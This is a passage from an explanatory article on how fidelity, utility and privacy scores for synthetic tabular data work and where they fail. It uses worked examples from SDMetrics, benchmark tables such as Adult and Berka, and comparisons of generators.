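# Privacy and utility scores for synthetic tabular data: what they measure and what they miss

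## Synthetic tables and the three questions asked of them

Synthetic tabular data is an artificial table with the same columns as a real one and rows generated by a statistical model of the real records. Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, trace the idea to the statistician Donald Rubin, who proposed in 1993 that agencies publish records drawn from a model in place of those of actual respondents. Under their definition, the model must use individual real records. They call a table "simulated" if it is built only from summary statistics and expert knowledge.

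Organisations make such tables because privacy law and their own promises to the people in the data restrict how they can share the real ones. Crawford (2026), in *Longitudinal Education Outcomes synthetic data*, describes a small artificial version of England's linked school, university, tax and benefit records. Researchers can download it under licence, judge whether the real data would suit their project, and start writing code before they have access. It keeps the layout of the real tables and some properties of single variables, such as averages and the share of missing values. According to LNDS's *Synthetic data*, Luxembourg's National Data Service and the country's statistics office made synthetic versions of the 2021 census for similar reasons.

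The US Census Bureau has a more demanding use in mind. It already publishes a sample of real records from the American Community Survey, protected by coarsening, capping and perturbing values. *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey* (Freiman, Totty and Dajani) compares that sample with fully synthetic records on about 1,700 modelled statistics. Almost 300 of these cannot be calculated from the public sample because the protections have removed the necessary detail. For the rest, the synthetic records led to the same conclusion as the Bureau's internal data (a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect, or neither) 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the public sample. The Bureau would still encourage users to check final results against the internal data through a validation service.

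### From real rows to synthetic ones

The analyst sets some real rows aside as a holdout, fits a generator to the remaining training rows, and samples as many new rows from it as needed. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, add a repair step after sampling because a table can match the real distributions and still contain errors such as children marked as married.

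Two public tables appear often in this research. One is *Adult* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1996), which has 48,842 rows and 14 features, including age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, as about 24% do. The rows describe respondents to the March 1994 Current Population Survey, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), though people often call the table census data. Hundreds of papers had relied on *Adult* before *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found idiosyncrasies in it that limit how far results carry over to other data.

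The other table, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), covers 30,000 clients in Taiwan. Its 23 features include credit limit, age, sex and education, as well as monthly repayment status, bills and payments from April to September 2005. The task is to predict which clients will default. According to OpenML, 6,636 of them (22%) did.

*Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits the Adult dataset into 28,943 training rows, 3,618 validation rows and 16,281 test rows, and Default into 24,000, 3,000 and 3,000. Researchers use validation rows to choose settings, so these rows can influence the generator even though it never trains on them. A clean holdout has to stay out of that step too. Researchers can then use the holdout rows to test a predictor trained on synthetic rows, and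 to see how close a synthetic row would come to real people whom the generator never saw. Set sizes matter when measuring closeness, because a larger set of real rows offers more chances of a near neighbour.

### The generators

The crudest generator samples each column independently, drawing an age from the ages in the table, an occupation from the occupations, and so on. This preserves the distribution of each column but loses the relationships between columns. With Adult, it would produce many rows that combine "Husband" with "Female".

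A Bayesian network keeps some of the relationships between columns. It is a graph in which each node is a column and the arrows mark dependence. The generator fills in one column at a time, drawing each value from that column's distribution given the values in the columns that point to it. PrivBayes is a version of this method that *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) describes as a popular baseline. It chooses the arrows by how much information one column gives about another, and it adds noise to the resulting frequencies to protect privacy.

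SMOTE began in 2002 as a way to add examples to classes that had too few. It takes a real row p and one of its nearest neighbours q, picks a random α between 0 and 1, and returns αp + (1 − α)q, a point on the line between them. It keeps the training rows and interpolates between them instead of fitting a model.

Lei Xu and colleagues introduced two neural generators, CTGAN and TVAE, in *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019). CTGAN trains two networks against each other. One turns random noise into rows, the other classifies rows as real or synthetic, and the first learns to produce rows that the second misclassifies. TVAE is an autoencoder, in which one network encodes each row as a vector and another reconstructs the row from that vector. Feeding random vectors to the second network produces new rows. Both methods have special handling for numerical columns whose distributions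 have several peaks and for rare categories.

Diffusion models generate data by learning to remove noise. In TabDDPM (Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022), training adds noise to real rows over a hundred or a thousand small steps, and a network learns to reverse them. Numerical columns receive Gaussian noise. In a categorical column with K possible values, each step keeps the current value with probability 1 − β and otherwise redraws it uniformly from all K. To generate rows, the model starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards. TabSyn (Zhang and colleagues) first encodes the whole row, both numbers and categories, as one continuous vector and runs the diffusion on those vectors. It needs fewer than 20 denoising steps.

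Language models can also generate synthetic tables. GReaT writes each row as a sentence of column names and values, shuffles the column order, fine-tunes a pretrained model on the sentences, and converts newly generated sentences back into rows.

The older methods are still in use. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) includes CTGAN and TVAE among its baselines, and *Usefulness of Quantile-Aware Diffusion Modeling for Highly Imbalanced Tabular Data* (2026) builds its generator on TabDDPM.

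### Resemblance, usefulness and exposure

Evaluators ask whether a synthetic table resembles the real one (fidelity), whether it serves its purpose (utility), and whether it exposes anyone (privacy exposure).

Fidelity is how closely the synthetic table's statistical properties match those of the real one. The usual measures compare single columns (shape scores) and pairs of columns (trend scores).

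Utility is how well the table serves a given use, and Cormode and colleagues point out that it has no universal definition. The English education table may be very good for preparing code but would not help estimate what a degree adds to earnings. For *What Are the Useful Characteristics of Synthetic Data?*, Oliver (2026) interviewed 19 researchers with experience of secure administrative or health data. She found uses from research planning to teaching and collaboration, but also uncertainty about what a given synthetic table was good for. She recommends building each table for a stated use.

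Machine-learning papers mostly test synthetic data for one use, prediction. They train a predictor on synthetic rows and test it on real holdout rows, a measure known as ML efficacy, and they often report the result as an AUC. Suppose a predictor gives risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two people who defaulted, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who paid. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a payer (all except 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

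A high AUC is good when a model ranks people by their likelihood of having a high income or defaulting on a loan, but bad for privacy when the task is to identify people whose records were in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of predictor, XGBoost, on real rows and on the output of several generators, and obtained these AUCs on real test rows:

| Rows used to train the predictor | Adult | Default |
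|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.927 | 0.770 |
| TabSyn | 0.915 | 0.764 |
| GReaT | 0.913 | 0.755 |
| TabDDPM | 0.907 | 0.758 |
| SMOTE | 0.899 | 0.741 |
| CTGAN | 0.886 | 0.696 |
| TVAE | 0.878 | 0.724 |

On Default even real rows reach only 0.770, so the whole contest takes place between 0.5 and that figure.

These results also show that utility and fidelity scores can differ widely. GReaT's error on the associations between pairs of columns in Default was 70%, against 2% for TabSyn, yet its AUC was only 0.009 lower. CoDi, a diffusion model like TabSyn, had nearly the same pairwise error as GReaT, 68%, but an AUC of 0.525, little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some columns hardly matter for the prediction. If so, a generator can get much of the table wrong and still score well on utility, provided the errors involve those columns.

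Weak predictors can also make synthetic data look more useful than real data. Kotelnikov and colleagues scored predictors on the Adult dataset with F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. Several simple predictors averaged 0.758 when trained on TabDDPM's synthetic rows and 0.750 when trained on real ones. CatBoost, a stronger predictor that they tuned carefully, scored 0.795 when trained on the synthetic rows and 0.815 when trained on the real ones.

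Privacy exposure is what the synthetic table or the generator reveals about the people in the real table. A synthetic table can follow rules about its form and still reveal a lot about them. For example, k-anonymity, an older standard, requires every record to match at least k − 1 others. Cormode and colleagues observe that anyone can satisfy it by publishing each true record k times.

### Overfitting, copying, leakage and population knowledge

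Discussions of exposure often run together four things that call for different evidence.

A generator overfits when it reproduces its training rows more closely than it does holdout rows from the same source. This gap is usually an average over the whole table.

Near-copying is about how close a synthetic row is to a real one. SMOTE produces near-copies almost by construction, because it creates rows between similar people, and those rows resemble both. But copying and overfitting can occur separately. In a table with few columns and broad categories, a generator that has learned only the population's distribution will match real rows by coincidence, and will match holdout rows as often as training rows. A generator can also overfit without copying anyone, by reproducing correlations that exist only in the training sample.

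A synthetic table leaks little about a person if it would have looked much the same without that person's record in the training data. Membership inference tests for this directly by trying to tell whether a given record was in the training data. An average can easily hide leakage about one person. If one unusual respondent among Adult's 28,943 training rows is badly exposed, a measure of overfitting across the table will barely change.

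A synthetic table is meant to teach readers about a population. If a synthetic version of Adult shows that most married managers with doctorates earn over $50,000, a reader can guess the income of such a manager, probably correctly. The guess works equally well for a manager who never answered the survey, and deleting any one respondent would not change it. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the output, restricts leakage about individuals but still allows this kind of inference. Correct guesses about a sensitive attribute are therefore evidence of a leak only if the attacker guesses more accurately for people in the training data than for comparable people outside it.

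Freiman and colleagues tested whether synthetic records resemble real ones because the generator trained on them. They simulated an intruder who matches the unprotected survey data to files containing names, and noted which households the intruder identified correctly. Then they generated synthetic data twice, with those households in the training data and without them. In Alabama, North Dakota and Pennsylvania, most of the identified records had a similar synthetic record somewhere in the state whether or not the generator had trained on them, and the two proportions differed by at most 1.1 percentage points. Within smaller local areas, most had no similar synthetic record, and the difference was at most 2.5 points. So a synthetic household that looks like a real one is weak evidence that the real one was in the training data. But the comparison covers many households at once, and a small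 difference could still come from a few unusual ones.

Memorization loosely means what a generator retains of particular training rows beyond the general pattern. Researchers disagree about whether useful synthetic data requires it. Robertson (2026), in *Making it up carefully*, reports that some researchers doubt that useful data can truly be anonymous. Kotelnikov and colleagues were more hopeful, calling TabDDPM's output a "sweet spot" for settings with privacy concerns. With CatBoost on the Adult table, it scored slightly higher than SMOTE's output (0.795 against 0.791), and on all their tables its rows were further from the real ones than SMOTE's were. On the Buddy table, the median distance from a synthetic row to its nearest real row was 0.143 for TabDDPM and 0.054 for SMOTE.

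That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is much weaker evidence about individuals, because half of the synthetic rows lie closer to real rows than the median and the comparison was with a method that interpolates between real people. It remains open whether a table can score high on utility while its generator memorizes little, and whether the answer depends on how memorization is measured.

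## The SDMetrics quality report: column shapes and column pairs

Papers on tabular generators usually report fidelity as a shape score, a trend score and a detection score. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, calls these the dominant fidelity measures and names SDMetrics as a widely used library that packages them. SDMetrics is open-source Python software from DataCebo and part of the Synthetic Data Vault (SDV). Its quality report compares real data with synthetic data. For a single table, the report has two parts, Column Shapes (the shape score) and Column Pair Trends (the trend score), and the overall score is the average of their scores. For databases with linked tables, the report adds two parts on the links between them.

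### Scoring single columns

For a numerical column, the report uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov complement. Take any value x, and work out what share of the real values lie at or below it and what share of the synthetic values do. The score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two shares at any x:

score = 1 − max |F_real(x) − F_synthetic(x)|

As SDV's *KSComplement* page explains, dates go through the same calculation after conversion to numbers.

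For a categorical column, the report uses the total variation complement. If R_k and S_k are the shares of real and synthetic rows in category k, then

score = 1 − ½ Σ |R_k − S_k|

The factor of ½ is needed because the sum counts every difference twice, once in the category that loses share and once in the category that gains it. Both formulas ignore missing values.

Here is a small example, with four real people and four synthetic ones. The rows do not correspond to each other across the table.

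| Real age | Real hours | Real homeowner | Synthetic age | Synthetic hours | Synthetic homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | no | 25 | 40 | no |
| 35 | 40 | no | 35 | 20 | yes |
| 45 | 40 | yes | 35 | 60 | yes |
| 55 | 60 | yes | 55 | 40 | yes |

Half of the real people are 35 or younger, compared with three quarters of the synthetic people. This gap of 0.25 is the largest at any age, so age scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The real and synthetic hours columns hold the same four values, so hours scores 1. Half of the real people own a home, compared with three quarters of the synthetic people, so home ownership scores 1 − ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75. The shape score is the average of the three, 0.83.

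### Scoring pairs of columns

For two numerical columns, the report calculates the Pearson correlation in each table. This number runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The score is

score = 1 − |ρ_synthetic − ρ_real| / 2

In the example on SDV's *CorrelationSimilarity* page, a real correlation of 0.93 and a synthetic one of 0.22 give a score of 0.64. In the small table above, age and hours have a correlation of 0.95 among the real people and exactly 0 among the synthetic ones, for a score of 0.53.

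Two categorical columns go through the total variation formula again, this time with the share of rows in each combination of categories:

score = 1 − ½ Σ |R_ab − S_ab|

SDV's *ContingencySimilarity* page explains why the formula compares these shares rather than the strength of the association. If subscribers are mostly in the United States in the real table and mostly in Mexico in the synthetic one, the association may be equally strong in both tables even though the shares differ.

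When one column is numerical and the other categorical, the report cuts the numerical column into bins, ten by default, and treats the bins as categories. With ten equal bins, each distinct age and each distinct number of hours in the small table gets its own bin. The real table has four combinations of age and home ownership, each with a 25% share. The synthetic table has no 35-year-old without a home (25 points too few), two 35-year-olds with one (50 too many) and no 45-year-old with one (25 too few). Half the sum of these differences is 0.5, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.5. For hours and ownership, the only difference is that the person working 20 hours owns a home in the synthetic table but not in the real one, so the score is 0.75.

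| Part of the report | Score |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.75 |
| Hours | 1.00 |
| Homeowner | 0.75 |
| **Shape score** | **0.83** |
| Age and hours | 0.53 |
| Age and homeowner | 0.50 |
| Hours and homeowner | 0.75 |
| **Trend score** | **0.59** |
| **Overall** | **0.71** |

Binning discards the order of the numbers. A generator that makes homeowners one bin too old gets the same score as one that makes them five bins too old, and differences within a bin don't affect the score.

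Since version 0.27.0 of the library, which SDV (2026) released on 29 January, the trend score has ignored pairs that have no trend in the real data. According to SDV's *Quality* page, a pair now counts only if its correlation in the real data is above 0.5 or below −0.5, or if its Cramér's V is above 0.3. Cramér's V measures the association between two categorical columns on a scale from 0 to 1. All three pairs in the small table pass. One has a correlation of 0.95, and the other two have Cramér's V values of 1 and 0.71.

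In a larger table, the new rule can change the score substantially. If eight of ten column pairs are nearly unrelated in both tables and score 0.98 each, while the two strongly related pairs score 0.60 each, the old average is 0.90 and the new one is 0.60. Not all researchers use the new rule. *XGenBoost* (March 2026), which presents a generator built from decision trees, defines its trend score as the average over all d(d − 1)/2 pairs of d columns. Trend scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same rule.

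### A relationship that no pair contains

Some relationships exist only among three or more columns. For example, the first two columns of a real table could record the tosses of two fair coins as "yes" or "no". The third column could be their exclusive-or, which is "yes" if exactly one of the two is "yes" and "no" otherwise. The table would then have four kinds of row (no-no-no, no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes and yes-yes-no), each making up a quarter of it.

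A generator that fills the three columns by separate coin tosses produces all eight combinations equally often, so half of its rows break the rule. Each column is still half "yes" and half "no", so the shape score is 100%. Any two columns show their four combinations at 25% each, as in the real table, so every pair also scores 100%. In a finite sample, chance would pull these scores slightly lower. A predictor trained on real rows gets the third column right every time. One trained on the synthetic rows averages 50% accuracy on real rows, because "yes" and "no" are equally common in the synthetic third column whatever the first two contain.

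Under the new rule the report would discard all three pairs, because none has any association in the real table. That removes a misleading 100%, but the report still would not show the lost relationship. If the table also had two strongly correlated columns that the generator reproduces well, such as age and years of work experience, the trend score would again be close to 100%, based on that one pair. SDV acknowledges that the library has no explicit similarity measure for three or more columns, and suggests its detection and ML efficacy measures instead, which can take more columns into account.

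Generators that learn from small groups of columns do fail on such data. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026) reports a test on a simulated table in which the label depends on whether the number of positive features is odd or even, so changing the sign of any one feature flips the label. With five features, predictors trained on every baseline generator's output did no better than guessing. Those generators work from frequency tables for groups of columns, and with d yes/no features a complete table needs 2^d frequencies for each value of the label. The generators also had to add noise for privacy, which makes large tables even harder to estimate.

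The exclusive-or is an extreme case, since real columns that matter together usually show some relationship in pairs as well. Zhang tested the trend score on more ordinary data, Adult and three other public tables, using a generator that draws every column independently. The score still came out at 0.69 to 0.79. Across his experiments, destroying the relationships between columns in this way cut F1 for predicting the rarer class by 0.38 to 0.61.

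The correlation formula explains part of this. If two numerical columns have a real correlation of ρ and a synthetic correlation of 0, their score is 1 − |ρ|/2. A pair with a real correlation of 0.2 then scores 0.90, and even a perfectly correlated pair scores 0.50. The new rule drops the weak correlations, and the remaining pairs would score between 0.50 and 0.75 if their synthetic correlation were 0. A generator that has learned nothing about how the numerical columns relate can therefore still get a trend score of 0.70.

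A useful remedy is to shuffle each column of the real table separately and score the result next to the synthetic table. Yang, Eaves and colleagues (2024) did this in *Structured Evaluation of Synthetic Tabular Data*. On a table of 215 students, the output of CTGAN and a related generator, CopulaGAN, scored much like the shuffled copy. Both generators had learned the individual columns but not the dependencies between them. On a census table with almost 300,000 rows, both did well.

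### A generator that copies

A generator that returns its training rows verbatim scores 100% throughout, because it reproduces the distribution of every column and the relationship between every pair of columns. SDV uses this case, real data compared with itself, to explain what a score of 100% means.

*How Well Does Your Tabular Generator Learn the Structure of Tabular Data?* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) included such a copy in its benchmark. The copy scored 1.00 on shape and trend and 0.00 on two measures of copying, one of them the normalised distance from synthetic rows to the closest training row, where higher is safer. SMOTE, which interpolates between real people's rows, came closest to copying. On the classification tables, it had the best trend score of the nine generators, 0.93, and the smallest distance to the training rows, 0.11.

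A generator that had learned the population perfectly and copied nobody would score less than 100%, because two samples from the same population always differ a little. Yang and colleagues therefore propose a more realistic target, the score that a random half of the real table gets when it is treated as synthetic and compared with the other half. A generator that scores well above this level is reproducing chance features of its training sample as well as the general pattern.

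The quality report leaves out relationships among three or more columns. SDV's reason, given on its *Quality Report API* page, is that beyond a certain point, very high similarity of that kind indicates that the synthetic data is just a copy. That is a fair warning against maximising such a measure, but a copy still gets full marks in the report because it matches the real data on single columns and pairs. Detecting copies requires comparing individual rows, and the library's privacy measures are separate from the quality report.

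### What the averages hide

The trend score weights every pair of columns equally. The Default table has 24 columns including the target, which makes 276 pairs. If a generator loses a correlation of 0.9 between two of the monthly bills and gets everything else right, that pair scores 0.55 but the average is still 99.8%. The new rule helps because it leaves fewer pairs in the average. If 40 pairs remained, the trend score would be 98.9%, which would still look excellent to anyone who did not check the scores of individual pairs. An analyst studying how debts build up from month to month may be using the table because of that one pair.

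Rare categories have little weight for a similar reason. If one person in a thousand belongs to a category that the generator never produces, the column's score falls from 100% to 99.9%. In Adult's 28,943 training rows, that category would contain about 29 people, and losing it would lower the average of 15 columns by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Users also can't tell from a column's score what went wrong. SDV's *TVComplement* page says that a score below 1 may come from a missing category or from different frequencies, and refers users to a separate measure, CategoryCoverage.

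Recent generators produce some categories too often or too rarely. *Beyond Distribution Matching* compares the synthetic and real counts for each category. On a table of news articles, TabDDPM produced far too many rows for two days of the week and too few for several others. On a table of online shoppers, several generators were further off than the paper's own method on the counts for the smaller regions.

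Extreme values can change an average greatly while barely affecting the Kolmogorov–Smirnov complement, which measures what share of the values is out of place but not how far. If the real table has 99 people who owe $1,000 each and one who owes $1 million, a synthetic column of 100 people who each owe $1,000 scores 0.99, even though the average debt has fallen from $10,990 to $1,000. SDV's *Quality Metrics* page lists a separate measure, RangeCoverage, for whether the synthetic values span the real range. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) examines the tails separately by tracking the share of values beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles. For TVAE on Adult, the centres of the numerical columns matched closely, and most of the difference was in the lower tails.

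Synthetic data can contain impossible combinations and still get a high score for the pair of columns in which they occur. For example, half the people in a real table might be men and 2% might be pregnant, all of them women. A generator that ignores the relationship between sex and pregnancy would make 1% of its rows pregnant men, so half of its pregnant people would be male. The share of each of the four combinations would be off by one percentage point, and the pair would score 98%. Under the new rule, the pair would get no score, because Cramér's V for the real table is only about 0.14, below the threshold of 0.3. It is that low because pregnancy is rare, even though no man in the table is pregnant.

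Binning can also conceal such errors. If ages from 0 to 100 are split into ten equal bins, a 14-year-old veteran falls in the same bin as a 19-year-old one. SDNist, an evaluation tool from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, checks directly for 30 impossible pairs of values, including a disabled veteran under 15. *A Comparison of SynDiffix Multi-table versus Single-table Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that SDNist found 12 inconsistencies in the output of SynDiffix, a generator that makes a separate small table for each analysis. Only two comparable techniques had fewer, with 4 and 0.

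Business records have rules of this kind too. *LLM-TabLogic* (2025) gives two examples: delivery dates depend on order dates, and total prices follow from price, quantity and discount. The price rule involves four columns, so no pair can express it. The date rule involves only two, but if the orders span three years, those columns will correlate almost perfectly even when many synthetic delivery dates fall a few days before the order dates. *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Long, Xu and Brintrup, 2025) proposed three measures for such rules and tried them on a real industrial table. Existing generators often broke fixed hierarchies, such as geographic ones, and dependencies such as the order of events.

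SDMetrics can check rules in a separate diagnostic report. According to SDV's *Diagnostic* page, the default checks include whether numbers stay within the range of the real data and whether categories exist in the real table. A row describing a pregnant man passes these checks because "male" and "pregnant" are both valid values. The report flags this row only if the user has specified a rule against that combination.

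### What a good score is worth

SDV's *Data Quality* page describes a high score as a sign of statistical similarity in the properties tested and "a proxy of the overall utility", but not a guarantee. SDV recommends trying the synthetic data in its intended use as soon as possible, and says many users find data with imperfect scores effective. It does not present the score as evidence of privacy, and it warns that the saved report could leak sensitive details about the real data.

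Synthetic data can score high even when it preserves none of the relationships between columns. Zhang's tables scored almost 80% with no relationships left in them, and the sex and pregnancy pair scored 98%. So SDV goes too far in suggesting that a score of 80% means about 80% of the trends are similar. Scores are high partly because a 0% would require synthetic data with patterns opposite to the real ones, as SDV explains, and no ordinary generator produces that. The useful part of the scale runs from the score of a shuffled table to the score of a second real sample, and both depend on the data.

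Low scores are more informative than high ones. Yang and colleagues point out that if two tables come from the same joint distribution, every column and every pair of columns must also match, apart from chance differences between samples. A clear mismatch in one column therefore shows that the generator has the distribution wrong, but matches in all columns and pairs don't show that relationships among three or more columns are right. In their tests on a 1,000-row table from the travel company Expedia, a diffusion model produced only one value for each categorical column. The shape score detects this, because a column filled with a single category scores only 0.30 if that category makes up 30% of the real data.

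The check also takes little compute, and its individual scores help locate problems that the overall score doesn't. In the small table of homeowners, which scores 0.71 overall, they show that the hours column is fine and that the problem is in how age relates to the other two columns. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) similarly describes fidelity measures in general as poor predictors of performance in later tasks but useful for seeing how the tables differ. It adds that fidelity is a requirement in itself for some purposes, such as releasing census data.

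However, the shape score can miss even simple faults. On the Expedia table, GReaT left blanks in columns that had none in the real data. The shape formulas skip missing values, so a column that is half blank can still score 100%.

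## Bank transactions: a table in which order matters

The trend score in the quality report compares pairs of columns. Reordering the rows of either table leaves the score unchanged, so it cannot measure how a value changes from one row to the next. This hardly matters for Adult, where each person has one row, but it matters for bank records, where a client's rows form a history.

A common test case is Berka, the anonymised records of a Czech bank from the 1990s. It has over a million transactions by about 5,000 clients, and linked tables on accounts, loans and demographic details. Each transaction has a date, an amount and the resulting account balance.

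### Shuffled dates

Suppose two clients each start with a balance of 500 and make one transaction a day for four days. A generator copies their rows but shuffles each client's dates.

| Client | Day | Real amount | Real balance | Shuffled amount | Shuffled balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +300 | 800 | −300 | 200 |
| A | 2 | −300 | 500 | +300 | 800 |
| A | 3 | −300 | 200 | +300 | 500 |
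| A | 4 | +300 | 500 | −300 | 500 |
| B | 1 | −300 | 200 | +300 | 800 |
| B | 2 | +300 | 500 | −300 | 200 |
| B | 3 | +300 | 800 | −300 | 500 |
| B | 4 | −300 | 500 | +300 | 500 |

In the real table, each balance is the previous balance plus the day's amount. After the shuffle, this is not true for any of the six steps from one day to the next. On day 3, for example, client A deposits 300 into an account holding 800 and ends up with 500.

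The shuffled table still scores 100% on the quality report. Every column contains the same values, so the shape score is perfect. Each amount is still in the same row as its balance, so their correlation is 0.71 in both tables. The day's correlations with amount and balance are 0 in both tables. The current report would exclude those two pairs anyway, because their correlations in the real data are too weak.

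In a larger table, random shuffling would change the correlations with the date a little, and more if values drifted over time. Suppose balances had risen over the years, so that date and balance had a correlation of 0.6. If shuffling reduced it to 0, that pair would score 0.70. Even then, the report would show only the lost drift, not that the balances no longer add up.

### Measures that use the order

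SDMetrics has separate measures for sequences, but some of these also fail to detect the shuffle. One, described on SDV's *StatisticMSAS* page, calculates a number for each client, such as the mean balance, and compares the real and synthetic distributions of that number using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov complement. Shuffling a client's dates doesn't change the mean, median, spread, minimum or maximum. Another, described on SDV's *SequenceLengthSimilarity* page, makes the same comparison for the number of rows per client, which also stays the same.

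Inter-row similarity does detect the shuffle. According to SDV's *InterRowMSAS* page, it takes the difference between each value and the one before it within each client, pools these differences across clients, and compares the real and synthetic pools using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov complement. The real balances in the example change by −300 three times and by +300 three times. The shuffled ones change by −600, −300, 0, 0, +300 and +600. The share of differences at or below any given value never differs by more than 1/6 between the two pools, so the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The function takes no date column, so the analyst has to sort the rows by date first. If the shuffled rows were left in their original file order, the score would be a perfect 1.

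Autocorrelation measures how strongly a series resembles itself a few steps earlier. Kwon, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Seq2Synth*, a benchmark for tables of histories, compare it over H different delays:

score = 1 − (1/2H) Σ |ρ_h,real − ρ_h,synthetic|

where ρ_h is the autocorrelation at a delay of h steps. H is a quarter of the length of the series, up to 50. With four days, H is 1. Each client's balance has an autocorrelation of 0 in the real table and −0.5 in the shuffled one, so the score is 0.75.

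That calculation treats the clients separately. When clients' histories cover the same dates and are subject to the same influences, such as the state of the economy, Kwon and colleagues instead average across all clients on each date and calculate the autocorrelation of that average. In the example, the average balance is 500 on every day in both tables, so there is nothing to compare. This method can therefore miss errors in individual histories that cancel out in the average.

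Checking whether the previous balance plus the amount equals the new balance is more informative than either score. This rule holds for all six real steps and none of the shuffled ones. A generator could match the pooled differences perfectly and still pair them with the wrong amounts.

### Plausible rows on implausible dates

Kwon and colleagues tested eight generators on a subset of Berka with 900 histories of about 50 transactions each. ClavaDDPM, a diffusion model for linked tables, groups similar parent rows and generates child rows to suit each group. REaLTabFormer works like a language model, generating a client's rows one after another, each based on the earlier ones. The two scored almost the same on ordinary measures of columns and pairs of columns, at 0.948 and 0.951, but ClavaDDPM scored 0.59 on timestamps and REaLTabFormer scored 0.91.

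The timestamp score averages several checks that use only the dates: their order, duplicates, whether they fall within the real period, the gaps between them and the length of each history. Some failures are easy to fix. For example, many generators output a client's rows in no particular order, which can be corrected by sorting them by date.

Duplicate and missing dates are harder to fix. Rossmann, another table in the benchmark, has sales records for 223 shops on 61 consecutive days, so every gap between a shop's records should be exactly one day. In ClavaDDPM's output, 62.9% of gaps were longer than zero days and 40.2% were exactly one day. If each shop's 61 dates were drawn at random from the 61 days, with repeats allowed, and then sorted, the average figures would be 62.9% and 40.1%. ClavaDDPM therefore seems to have generated each date almost independently of the shop's other dates.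 For REaLTabFormer, both figures were above 99%.

Ordinary fidelity scores predicted these failures poorly. In 36% of pairwise comparisons between generators across seven datasets, the generator with the better ordinary score had the worse timestamp score.

Fraud detection depends on the same kind of detail, since a stolen card often produces a burst of payments within minutes. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (Sajja, 2026) tested CTGAN, TVAE and two other generators on gaps between payments, bursts, and how often fraudulent cards trigger rules such as "more than three transactions in an hour". Sajja divided the difference between real and synthetic data by the difference between two random halves of the real data, so a score of 1 means the synthetic data is as close to the real data as another real sample would be. The four generators scored between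 24 and 39.

The differences are far larger than chance would produce, but those ratios don't measure how much they would matter to a bank. The difference between two real halves shrinks as a table grows, so the same error produces a higher ratio in a larger table. The effect on the hourly rule is easier to interpret. The rule fired much less often on CTGAN's fraudulent cards than on real ones, so a bank that used the synthetic data to set its threshold would have set it wrongly. Yet a fraud classifier trained on CTGAN's rows reached an AUC of 0.798 on real data, not far below the 0.903 for one trained on real rows.

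Sajja also proves that generators which draw every row independently cannot reproduce bursts. In real fraud, one short gap between transactions tends to follow another. If a generator draws dates independently, the correlation between successive gaps is zero or negative, however much training data it has.

### Links between tables

A bank's database also needs the right number of transactions for each account. SDV's *CardinalityShapeSimilarity* page defines cardinality as the number of child rows per parent row, which here is the number of transactions per account. The measure applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov complement to these counts from the real and synthetic databases. Unlike sequence length, cardinality includes accounts with no transactions.

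Suppose half the real accounts have 10 transactions and half have 90, while every synthetic account has 50. The real and synthetic transaction tables are equally long and every column may match, but the cardinality score is only 0.5. Cardinality is one of two parts the quality report adds for linked tables. According to SDV, the other, "intertable trends", compares pairs of columns from different tables, such as a client's region and the amount of a transaction. Like the trend score, it ignores the order of events.

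In *Beyond Marginals*, Gupta, Dey and Dwivedi (2026) compared three multi-table generators on a database of Formula 1 races with 11 tables and about 534,000 rows, and on an artificial online shop with six tables. They scored the marginals (the distributions of single columns) and ML utility, which here is the ML efficacy of an XGBoost model divided by its score when trained on real rows.

| Database | Generator | Marginal score | ML utility |
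|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 | ClavaDDPM | 73.8% | 26.5% |
| Formula 1 | RC-TGAN | 67.1% | 56.4% |
| Formula 1 | RSDG | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| Online shop | ClavaDDPM | 70.7% | 50.0% |
| Online shop | RC-TGAN | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| Online shop | RSDG | 64.1% | 79.5% |

Gupta and colleagues call all the marginal scores acceptable, although ML utility ranged from 27% to 80%. In both databases, the ranking by utility is the reverse of the ranking by marginals. ClavaDDPM also had the best scores for relationships between columns and between tables, so those scores would not have predicted its low utility either.

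"Acceptable" is a generous description of the marginal scores, however. Each score is an average of 1 − ½ min(1, v/τ), where v is the measured difference and τ the tolerated one. It cannot fall below 50%, however poorly a column is reproduced, so 64–74% is in the lower half of the possible range. Only ClavaDDPM exceeded the framework's 70% pass mark. The utility figures are also unreliable, because the software could choose which column to predict by a simple rule, and some columns can barely be predicted from the others. All three generators ran on default settings. The study shows that marginal scores cannot replace a test of utility, but six results are too few to suggest that better marginals make utility worse.

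### Training a forecaster

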